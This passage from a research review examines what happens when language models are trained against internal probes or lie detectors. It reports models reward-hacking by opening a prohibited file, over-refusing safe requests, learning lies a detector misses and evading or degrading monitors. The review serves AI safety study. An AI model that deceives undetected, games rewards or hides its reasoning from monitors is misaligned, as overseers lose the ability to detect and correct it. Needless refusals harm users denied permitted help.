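Even if the monitor has a blind spot, the filtered model gives no more undetected bad replies than the unfiltered one. But the developer loses the 90 detected replies, which might have prompted an investigation that uncovered the other ten. The filter also removed the good examples that cause false alarms, so the model may set off fewer of them too. The monitor could then flag almost nothing, but that would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

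The blind-spot result depends on several further assumptions. The model has to learn from as few as 100 examples, its misbehaviour has to resemble them, and the probe has to score the model's replies much as it scored the training texts. Emergent misalignment is an exception to the second assumption, because subtle flaws in the data can lead to open malice, which the probe may well detect. Misbehaviour can also come from the model's original training, which the filter did not cover.

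A lower threshold may also help. If the developer removed every example that scored above 0.5, the remaining bad examples might score around 0.4 and most good ones below 0.1. The model's bad replies would then score below the old threshold, but the monitor would not be degraded, because it would still separate them from good replies. A lower threshold won't help if the missed examples score the same as good ones.

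Someone wrote the 100 examples before the probe ran and would have worded them the same way without it. A single pass can therefore leave a blind spot in the data, but it doesn't reward the model for finding new ways around the probe.

People can still adapt to the probe. If a developer pays a supplier only for examples that pass the probe, the supplier may learn to write examples that pass. A developer who tries twenty filters and keeps the model that scores best on the probe has used the probe to select models as well as data.

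### When the model writes the data

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, a paper on reinforcement learning, shows how close filtering is to using a reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes fine-tuning on filtered data as maximizing

$$\sum_y \mu(y)\,R(y)\,\log\pi(y)$$

where $\mu(y)$ is how often a response $y$ occurs before filtering, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives it, and $R(y)$ can be 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. With a fixed pool, $\mu$ does not depend on the model. But in several established methods the model writes the responses itself, and the developer trains it on those that pass. If the developer repeats this, each round's responses depend on what the filter kept in the round before, and the feedback loop returns.

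Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop leads. In their setup, a curator sees several samples from the current model and picks one, with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the curator's reward for sample $x$. The next model trains on the picks. If the curator chooses from many samples and the model can learn any distribution, one round changes the probability of $x$ from $p_t(x)$ to

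$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The denominator only keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, so after $t$ rounds the original probability of $x$ has been multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Reinforcement learning gives the same result if it maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight $1/t$, for moving away from the original model, so adding rounds is equivalent to weakening the penalty.

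Ferbach and colleagues focused mainly on images, but the formula applies equally to text scored by a probe. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good and have a reward of 0. Another 9% are openly bad and have a reward of −2. The last 1% are bad but worded so reassuringly that the probe scores them above good answers, giving them a reward of 0.5.

| Rounds of selection | Good | Openly bad | Disguised bad |
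|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 96.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 88.1% | under 0.1% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 37.7% | under 0.1% | 62.3% |

One round of selection cuts the total share of bad answers from 10% to 3.1%. After five rounds the share is higher than at the start, and after ten most answers are bad, even though the average probe score improves every round. So repeated selection can increase undetected harm, unlike the single pass over fixed text. The increase happens only because the disguised answers score better than good ones. If both had a reward of 0, the disguised share would level off at about 1.1%.

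The formula only changes how likely the model is to give answers it could already give. Real fine-tuning also generalises, so the tuned model might produce disguises the original model would never have written. Mixing in original data limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the best fit to that data, though the expected reward still rises. In their experiments on small images, selecting by a classifier's confidence amplified the classifier's biases.

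A selection bias can also spread to a second model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) describes two image models, one trained partly on its own curated images and the other partly on curated images from the first. Increasing the curated share of the first model's training data made both models' images turn warm-toned sooner.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a forum post, compares repeated selection to evolution. It describes a hypothetical robot that measures activity in people's amygdalas, a part of the brain involved in anger, and repeatedly removes the angriest half of the population. Over many generations, anger would move to a part of the brain that the robot doesn't measure. If the robot did this only once and evolution then stopped, the remaining people really would be less angry. The post therefore recommends training on internal signals only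 at the very end, with no capability training afterwards, and running safety evaluations on the version from before that step. It also acknowledges that the blind-spot problem remains, because any ill intent left after a single round will be better hidden.

### Labels, rewards and loss terms

The other uses of a signal differ in what training can change in response to it.

| Use of the probe | How often it runs | What training can change in response |
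|---|---|---|
| Filtering fixed text | Once | Nothing, because the text is already chosen |
| Filtering the model's own answers repeatedly | Every round | The wording of later answers |
| Labelling fixed pairs | Once | Which kinds of wording the model prefers |
| Reward | Every step | The wording, and the activations as a side effect |
| Loss term | Every step | The activations directly |

Labelling preference pairs with a probe puts more pressure on the model than filtering does, even if the probe runs only once, because DPO can push the model further towards what the probe prefers than any response in the data goes. Random labelling errors will largely cancel out. But if the probe consistently prefers disguised harm to a blunt, harmless answer, every such pair teaches the model to disguise harm. Responses can't adapt to the probe if the dataset is fixed, but they can if the developer has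 the updated model write new pairs and labels those with the same probe.

With a reward, the pressure lasts throughout training. If $R(y)$ is the task reward for an answer $y$, $s(y)$ is the probe's score for misbehaviour and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the standard update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y)-\lambda s(y))\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The probe's score only scales the update for each answer. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 literature review from the research group Aether, explains that no gradient passes through the probe, so training does not directly teach the model to write the same answer with different activations. The model can still learn wording that lowers the score, for example by presenting a hard-coded test result as a sensible engineering decision. Its activations may also drift in a way that happens to lower the score. Goodfire's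 frozen copy keeps this drift from affecting the reward but does not stop the model from learning such wording.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post in favour of using internal signals in training, argues that a model rewarded using an accurate probe will be slow to learn to evade it. Suppose the model produces 32 answers and the probe flags 16 of them as cheating. An accurate probe will have missed very few cheating answers among the other 16, so training mostly reinforces honest answers.

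This works only if the model can find honest answers that succeed. On a very hard task, the model might solve the problem honestly once in 32 attempts and cheat in the other 31. A probe that caught 28 of the cheats, about 90%, would leave training to reinforce three undetected cheats and one honest answer. The same probe can therefore be safe as a reward on one task and counterproductive on another. The post also concedes that its reasoning probably fails for a superintelligent model that is actively working out how to subvert the probe.

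A loss term makes escape much easier, because the gradient passes through the probe. The harmfulness probe in the opening example had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and an offset of −1, and it gave the activation (1.2, 0.4, 0.6) a score of 1.3. The gradient of that score with respect to the activation is the three weights. Subtracting about a quarter of each weight from the matching number changes the activation to roughly (0.70, 0.65, 0.48) and lowers the score to about zero. Later layers can still read the harmful content from directions the probe ignores. Cheating probably depends on circuits throughout the model, which take longer to change than a single direction.

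However, the easiest ways for a model to learn to evade a probe may not be the ones that most damage later monitoring. A loss term on one linear probe might defeat only that probe, so a new probe could still read the same information. Some critics suspect that rewards do more damage, because a model that has learned to write or reason differently may evade many probes at once. When a probe is used to filter data, its blind spot affects later monitoring only if the monitor shares it.

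### A better model or a better test

Even if training on a signal weakens it as a monitor, the improvement in behaviour could be worth it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which it is not. A developer has a list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, one that has the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas at random and discards the models that fail, half of those that pass will be aligned, because for every 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass. If the developer instead adds the test to the loss, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass it, the share of aligned models will probably stay at about 10%.

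A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on the test might also make more models aligned. Bayes' rule separates the two effects:

$$\text{odds(aligned, given a pass)}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\text{odds(aligned)}$$

Training on the test can lower the ratio on the right of the formula while raising the odds that multiply it. The table applies the formula to the original example and to three made-up outcomes of this training.

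| Use of the test | Models that are aligned | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of training | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Used in training, test ruined | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| Used in training, test weakened | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Used in training, test ruined | 60% | 1 | 60% |

So whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on numbers that nobody knows for real models. Keeping the test in reserve also requires more training runs. Only 18% of models pass in the first row, so the developer would need five or six attempts on average, and few companies would discard that many large models. But without another test, a developer who has ruined this one can't tell whether 30% or 60% of the models are aligned.

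The example also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. In reality, several failures in a row would suggest that the developer's remaining ideas are worse than expected. And if 1% of models were aligned and aligned models were twice as likely to pass, then even with a reserved test, only about 2% of the models that passed would be aligned.

The worked example supports using the probe for a single filtering pass, since bad replies fell by 90% and undetected ones did not increase. But the developer could filter with a text judge instead and keep the probe for monitoring, so the gain that matters is how much the probe improves on filtering with the judge alone. If that gain is as small as the one from Reddy and colleagues' gradient filter when it removed 5% or 10% of the data, it hardly justifies any damage to a good monitor.

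In reinforcement learning, the probe's practical advantage can be much larger. Goodfire spent roughly $2,500 training a model to make fewer false claims, using about 360 steps with rewards from a probe. The same budget would have covered three to five steps with a language-model judge that searched the web.

### Reserving internal signals or studying their use

The strictest position comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, who in 2025 called training on such signals "the most forbidden technique". His rule, as quoted in Long's *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, is to train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or on any technique for analysing that method. The reason given is that developers use this analysis to detect misbehaviour, and training on it would teach the model to obscure its thinking. Read literally, the rule also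 forbids filtering data with a probe, but this reason does not apply to fixed text.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an earlier version of the argument, quoted in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*. He claims that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned ones that are harder to detect. This allows for some real improvement, so the dispute is about how much of each effect a given method produces.

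Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has a narrower rule. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, he would keep some measure of alignment, and anything remotely similar to it, out of training. Developers could then use some internal signals in training as long as they kept others for checking the result. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar. Two probes might use different data and layers but miss the same kinds of misbehaviour, or both might get worse when training targets one of them.

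Critics of Goodfire's plans to use internal signals in training also argue that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and then its activations. If the developer trains on the activations too and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved or may have hidden the problem, and the developer has nothing deeper to check. The critics also worry that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide misbehaviour.

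Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2026 for more research on using internals in training. All training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow outputs as targets but forbid internals. Internal signals might capture things that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it classified the situation as monitored. Nanda also doubts that these signals are reliable enough yet to serve as a final test. If they aren't, reserving them for that purpose protects less than the critics assume. But Nanda does not claim to know that the technique will be safe for training leading models.

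Nanda does single out refitting the probe regularly during training, for example every 100 steps, as riskier. If the model is trained against a frozen probe, the developer can probably fit a new one afterwards. But each refitted probe picks up information that the last one lost, and training then pushes the model to make that unreadable too, until perhaps no simple probe can read its activations. Nanda presents this as a guess and notes that refitting would probably also make the training more effective, so a frozen probe may be safer for monitoring but less effective at changing behaviour.

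Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, accepts that training a model against a probe in the obvious way teaches the model to evade it. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in 2026, proposes methods that avoid "fighting backprop", or trying to block something the training data requires. For example, if a model trains on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate, removing the pirate direction from the gradient will eventually fail, because the model must still produce pirate speech to match the text and will learn another way to represent it. McGrath also suggests using separate tools for training, where they have to be fast, and for final testing, where they can be slower and more thorough. As McGrath acknowledges, this separation has limits if all the tools depend on the same assumptions about how models represent information, and it would need extensive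 testing before anyone used it on a leading model.

Any such separation also has to work in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second independent incident of this kind. A company could make the same mistake with a probe it meant to reserve for monitoring.

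Others in the debate think the harm depends on how easily a model can hide the relevant feature without hurting its own performance, and on how strongly training rewards the behaviour that the feature reveals. If avoiding shutdown helped a model with its task, a linear probe for plans to avoid shutdown would do badly on both counts, because training would reward the behaviour and the model could represent the plan in another direction with little loss of performance. A signal that the model needs for its own reasoning would be harder to hide. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, also argues in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* that the harm depends on the circumstances, and gives human compassion as a possible example of internal signals feeding usefully into a reward. On this view, filtering is among the safer uses of a probe, because it removes examples that reward the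 misbehaviour instead of penalizing the model for signs of it.

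## What happened to probes used in training

Researchers have now run several of the experiments needed to address this dispute. The results depend largely on how the probe is used in training, and also on what counts as spoiling it. A probe can be evaded, meaning that it scores bad behaviour below its old alarm threshold, or degraded, meaning that it separates bad behaviour from good less well than before, whatever the threshold.

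Suppose a probe flags replies that score above 0, and it gives two harmful replies scores of 2 and 4 and two harmless ones −3 and −1. If training lowers all four scores by 5, the probe no longer flags the harmful replies, but they still score higher than the harmless ones, so the AUROC is still 1. Moving the threshold to −5 separates the two sets again. If training instead makes the two sets of scores overlap, no threshold can fully separate them.

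### Probes that played no part in training

Fine-tuning can damage a probe even when nobody trains on its scores. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four monitoring tasks, then changed the models in twelve ordinary ways and applied the probes unchanged. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and left it below 0.70 in 14%. Storing the weights at lower precision rarely lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more.

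The frequency of large drops also depended on the probe's task. Across all twelve changes, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, and only 8% for probes that tell dangerous requests from safe ones that sound similar. New probes fitted to the changed models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present in the models.

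Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model trained on a coding reward that did not involve a probe. The performance of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint ended at 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the drop.

Even ordinary training can produce a model that evades a monitor. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning can teach a model to bluff, uses a probe that gives positive scores to problems whose answers the model can derive. In ten training runs that collapsed, scores averaged 22 to 27 for derivable problems and 2 to 13 for underivable ones. The old threshold of zero would therefore pass a typical problem of either kind, although the probe still separated the two kinds well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to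 0.99.

A drop after probe-guided training is therefore evidence against using the probe only if it is larger than the drop after the same training without the probe. Not every experiment includes that comparison.

### Labels for preference pairs

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe to label preference pairs before DPO began. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training, because the safety-trained version rarely wrote anything toxic. The model generated five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. The reply with the lowest toxicity score from the probe became the chosen response, and the one with the highest became the rejected response. In other runs, a text classifier or the average of ten probes supplied the scores.

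Before training, the text classifier labelled 23% of the model's replies as toxic. The table gives this rate after training and the AUROC of three kinds of probe. The held-out probes come from the original model but were not used for the labelling, and the new probes come from the trained model.

| Source of the labels | Toxic replies | Labelling probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
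| Text classifier | 11% | not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probe that supplied the labels still worked very well after training. More surprisingly, labelling with the text classifier seems to have damaged the probes more than labelling with a probe did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that probe-labelled DPO tends to preserve the features that the probe reads, because the model has to distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

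The evidence for this explanation is weak. The paper reports only one run per condition and describes the results as noisy. After training with the classifier's labels, the new probes did worse than the held-out ones, although a probe fitted to the current model should normally do at least as well. A shortage of toxic replies may be the cause. If the new probes were fitted on 500 replies, as the original ones were, only about 55 would have been toxic. The toxic replies that remain after training against a classifier may also be borderline cases, which are hard for any probe to classify.

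The text classifier also reduced toxicity more than the single probe did, but only by three replies in a hundred, and it had an advantage because the same classifier graded the results. Toxicity is usually visible in the text, and Wehner and Fritz did not expect a probe to beat a classifier at detecting it.

### A lie detector behind the labels

The labels in that experiment always favoured the reply that the probe scored as less toxic. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a more dangerous setup, in which the labels favour lies that the detector misses. Their dataset has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one prompt, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident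 and the deceptive one denies it.

The detector is a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5% of the data with correct labels. The labelling scheme imitates a company whose cheaper reviewers prefer the deceptive answer unless the detector raises an alarm, in which case an expert checks it. An undetected lie gets a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The probability that the lie becomes the chosen response is

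$$P(\text{lie chosen})=\frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}+e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

This is 73% for an undetected lie. For a detected lie the formula gives 12%, although the paper puts it at 5%.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels with either DPO or GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. A separate reward model, trained to predict the labels, scored the answers. They then used GPT-4o to judge how often the trained models lied.

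With DPO, the models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic levels of detector accuracy. The rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, roughly in line with the share of labels that favoured the lie. When the detector caught 82% of lies, the labels favoured the lie in about a fifth of the pairs, and the trained model lied in 15% of its answers. With GRPO, the models were mostly honest when the detector was accurate, but they lied in more than 85% of their answers once it caught fewer than roughly 70% to 75% of lies.

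The GRPO models must have learned to produce mainly the lies that the detector misses, because average rewards do not explain that jump. If the detector catches 70% of lies, a randomly chosen lie earns 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 on average, compared with 1 for the truth. Lying indiscriminately would earn more than telling the truth only if the detector caught less than a third of lies. Models can learn which lies escape detection under GRPO because they try many answers and get a score for each. DPO shows the model only one fixed pair per prompt, which makes this much harder to learn.

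A penalty for moving away from a trusted model also limited deception. GRPO maximizes

$$R(y)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for an answer, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the reference model. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much their output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies when $\beta$ was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. With a detector that caught about 91%, the penalty mattered much less.

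Those two detectors were the same probe with different thresholds. Allowing false alarms on 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% raised the share of lies caught from 68% to 91%, so accepting slightly more false alarms could prevent a very large increase in lying. Even with the same detector, a more powerful reward model generally led to more deception, presumably because it reproduced the detector's mistakes more accurately.

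The detector ran only once, on fixed text, as in DPO. But the reward model had learned to predict the detector's labels and used those predictions to score every new answer, so GRPO could still exploit the detector's errors. A developer who labels data with a probe therefore has to consider every later stage that uses those labels.

Cundy and Gleave tested the old detector on the trained models' answers, using activations from the original model. Their results therefore show how training changed the text, but not whether a probe on the trained model's own activations would have caught the lies.

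The scores suggest that the model trained with GRPO learned to evade the detector without making it useless. In one run with a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the trained model's answers were deceptive and almost all scored below the threshold. Many still scored far above truthful answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, a strong KL penalty, training on fixed data and a monitor that is not used for labelling.

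### When gradients pass through the probe

A probe acts more directly when it scores the model's answers during training. Fel and colleagues separate two ways in which the model can lower that score. Let $s_\theta(y)$ be the probe's score for an answer $y$, computed from the activations of the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$. In simplified form, the gradient of the average score is

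$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big]$$

When training minimizes the score, the first term makes high-scoring answers less likely. The second term changes the activations so that the same answer, word for word, gets a lower score. Training uses only the first term if the score is just a reward, and both terms if gradients flow through the score.

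For example, suppose a model cheats in 40% of its answers, and cheating answers score 3 while honest ones score −1. The average score is 0.6. If the model cuts its cheating to 10%, the average falls to −0.6. It also falls to −0.6 if the model still cheats in 40% of its answers but those answers now score 0. Both changes lower the penalty equally, but the second doesn't reduce the cheating.

Even without the second term, the activations can drift as training changes the weights. Fel and colleagues tested how much difference the term makes in two settings.

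The first was a number puzzle for Qwen3.5-9B. The model had to reach a target number by arithmetic, but its instructions gave only a range containing the target. A file held the exact number, but the instructions prohibited opening it. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also succeed honestly by learning this pattern.

On the number puzzle, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate at which the model opened the prohibited file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. When Fel and colleagues subtracted an internal score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file, and the rate of honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles with a similar prohibited file, although the model had not trained on chess. Models trained with the penalty opened the chess file in at most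 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% for the original model and 99% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the number puzzle.

Behaviour improved whether or not gradients flowed through the score, but the old probe lost much more accuracy when they did. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on prohibited and permitted actions) started at 0.98. After 150 updates it had fallen to 0.57 with gradients, barely better than chance, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 without them. A new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

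These figures are averages over three runs, which makes them more reliable than most results in this area. But balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so the fall to 0.57 could mean that the model evaded the probe, that the probe degraded, or both. The puzzle also had an honest solution that the model could easily learn, so it does not test the harder case in which cheating is almost the only way to succeed.

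Gradients damage a probe less when the penalty has little effect on the model. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. The trained model gave toxic replies 35% of the time, compared with 38% without the penalty, and the probe's AUROC was 0.942 instead of 0.974. They suggest that most scores fell while their order stayed nearly the same. Fel and colleagues' sycophancy penalty also sends gradients through the activations. It changed behaviour much more, yet the old direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931.

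### Frozen and continuously updated probes

If a model can lower a fixed probe's score without behaving better, one possible remedy is to keep updating the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and updated probes as the only source of safety training. For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B, which had no refusal training, and a Llama 3 8B model whose refusals they had removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B.

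At each step the model writes answers, and the probe gives each token $t$ a score $z_t$, with positive values indicating harm or dishonesty. With a single probe, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\,1+z_t)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, while a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. Gradients flow through the probe into the model.

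With a frozen probe, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the answers remained harmful. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which rates harmful compliance from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The frozen probe's scores had fallen for both harmful and harmless text, until the harmful text also scored below the threshold.

In the other condition, Libon and colleagues trained the probe further after every change to the model, using the same labelled examples but recomputing their activations with the current model. This greatly reduced harmfulness, while the selected models kept at least 95% of their performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

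Training also improved honesty on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The original Qwen model scored 0.47. The score rose to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. The improved answers were coherent. For example, the original model complied with a request to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, whereas the trained model disputed the premise.

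The harmfulness results are weaker examples of good behaviour. At the selected checkpoints, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they often changed the meaning of the request. For example, Llama answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish". A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. An answer with a low harmfulness score gives a malicious user little help, but it may also be useless to everyone else.

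The change was nevertheless hard to undo by removing the refusal direction, a standard method. This raised the harmfulness score of the ordinary safety-trained Llama from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07. This fits the fact that these models did not rely on explicit refusals.

After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the selected models. These detected harmful text with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, they scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 originally. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the same pattern for harmfulness, but its experiments are so similar that it may be an earlier version of this work and should not count as independent confirmation.

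These results show that the information remained readable, but not that the original probe still worked. Libon and colleagues do not report its AUROC after training. They report that the updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees as the model changed, so a probe that was not updated might well have stopped working.

### The original probe after training against harm

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and added the missing test of the original probe. They also tried rewards based on a harmfulness direction, computed on either the current model or a frozen copy of the original, without passing gradients through the score. For comparison, they ran DPO with labels from a text judge.

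The table shows results for Mistral and then Llama. Harmfulness is the StrongREJECT score on ClearHarm, a set of requests not used to choose the checkpoints. The next column shows the share of safe but dangerous-sounding requests that the models answered.

| Training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73, 0.72 | 98%, 98% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| DPO with a text judge | 0.38, 0.52 | 92%, 98% | 0.86, 0.87 |
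| Updated probe, with gradients | 0.21, 0.30 | 98%, 90% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.03 | 80%, 86% | 0.84, 0.85 |

The reward from a frozen copy reduced harmfulness most and left the original probe nearly intact, but the models trained with it refused many more safe requests. DPO with a text judge damaged the probe least but also reduced harmfulness least. The choice between them depends partly on how many unnecessary refusals a developer will accept.

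The rows differ in more than their use of gradients, so Fel and colleagues also made closer comparisons. Training with gradients through the probe lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether they kept it fixed or refitted it. A new linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. When they used the same probe only as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

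The same training without any harm penalty left the AUROC at 0.87, so ordinary drift cannot explain the large fall. Another test started with a loss based on harmfulness read from a frozen copy, then added a penalty on the trained model's own activations. This lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama. This is the strongest evidence that the direct gradient causes the damage, although each setting had only one run.

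AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so these falls mean that the original probe was degraded. Libon and colleagues describe their frozen probe as evaded by an overall shift in scores, with harmful and harmless text still separable. The plot showing this separation covers only the first five training steps and includes a second dimension besides the probe's direction. The two findings are compatible, because a probe could be evaded early and degraded later.

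How far the harmfulness direction turned didn't reliably show how badly the probe was damaged. Training with gradients turned the direction by up to 62 degrees in Mistral, but training with the reward from a frozen copy also turned it by about 50 degrees, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. Fel and colleagues explain that the direction joining the averages of two groups need not be the one that best separates them. A developer therefore has to test the probe itself rather than judge it by the angle.

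The gap between the original probe and newly trained ones grew with more training. After 400 updates against a probe with gradients, the original probe's AUROC for Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. Long training on the frozen-copy reward turned the answers into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were of little use.

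These experiments give some support to the view that using a monitor as a reward damages it less than using it in a loss term, at least for the original probe. They do not show that a probe is a safe reward in general, and the GRPO models that learned to lie are counterexamples.

### Repeated refitting and readability

Neel Nanda guessed that refitting a probe during training would change behaviour more effectively than using a frozen one, but might eventually make the concept unreadable. The experiments support the first half of this guess. In Libon and colleagues' tests, models were still fairly harmful after training with frozen probes, but not after training with updated ones.

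So far, updating the probe during training has done little more than freezing it to keep harmfulness readable from the model's internals. Libon and colleagues updated the probe after every training step, compared with every 100 steps in Nanda's example. They also tried replacing it after each step with one fitted from scratch. After this training, the best new linear probes had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.90 for harmfulness, although some later layers had become harder to read. Freezing the probe gave almost the same range, from 0.85 to 0.90, and the model behaved better.

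However, the training in this test was fairly light. The harmfulness runs lasted 50 steps and the honesty runs 30, with LoRA and a KL term that limited changes to the model. Fel and colleagues trained for 400 updates, which is a more demanding test but still far less training than a leading model gets. A model may also need to recognise harmful text to avoid writing it, which would make the concept more likely to stay readable. This would apply less to a concept the model could discard without losing anything.

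After some interventions, a new linear probe can miss information that is still present in nonlinear form. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to classify birds while using a method called LEACE to remove linear information about the background from one layer. At that layer, the old direction had an AUROC of 0.44 for the background and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. In the harmfulness experiment, by contrast, nonlinear probes improved on new linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, and the gain was similar without a harm penalty.

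### Whose text and whose activations

A deployed monitor reads a trained model's activations while that model writes its own replies. Most of the experiments differ from this setup in some way.

| Experiment | Who wrote the test text | Whose activations | Which probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wehner and Fritz | Trained model | Trained model | Original and new |
| Cundy and Gleave | Trained model | Original model | Original |
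| Fel and colleagues, number puzzle | Original model | Trained model | Original and new |
| Fel and colleagues, harmfulness | Other models | Trained model | Original and new |
| Libon and colleagues, main test | Other models | Trained model | New |

Using fixed text makes the comparison fair, because every model processes the same examples. It also avoids the problem that a successfully trained model produces few bad replies to test on. But it measures only how the activations have changed, so it will not detect whether a model has also learned wording that the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave's test captures changes in wording but not in the trained model's activations.

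Libon and colleagues applied a new probe to the trained Llama's harmless dessert recipe, and the probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". They take this as evidence that the model still represents the harmful concept. If a developer used such a probe to monitor the model, it could raise false alarms on harmless replies, and the AUROC on other models' text would not reveal this problem.

Only Wehner and Fritz tested probes on the trained model's own replies and activations together, which makes their measurement the most realistic. It is also among the least reliable, because they used the smallest model, ran each condition once, and studied a form of harm that a text classifier can detect.

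### Filtering once

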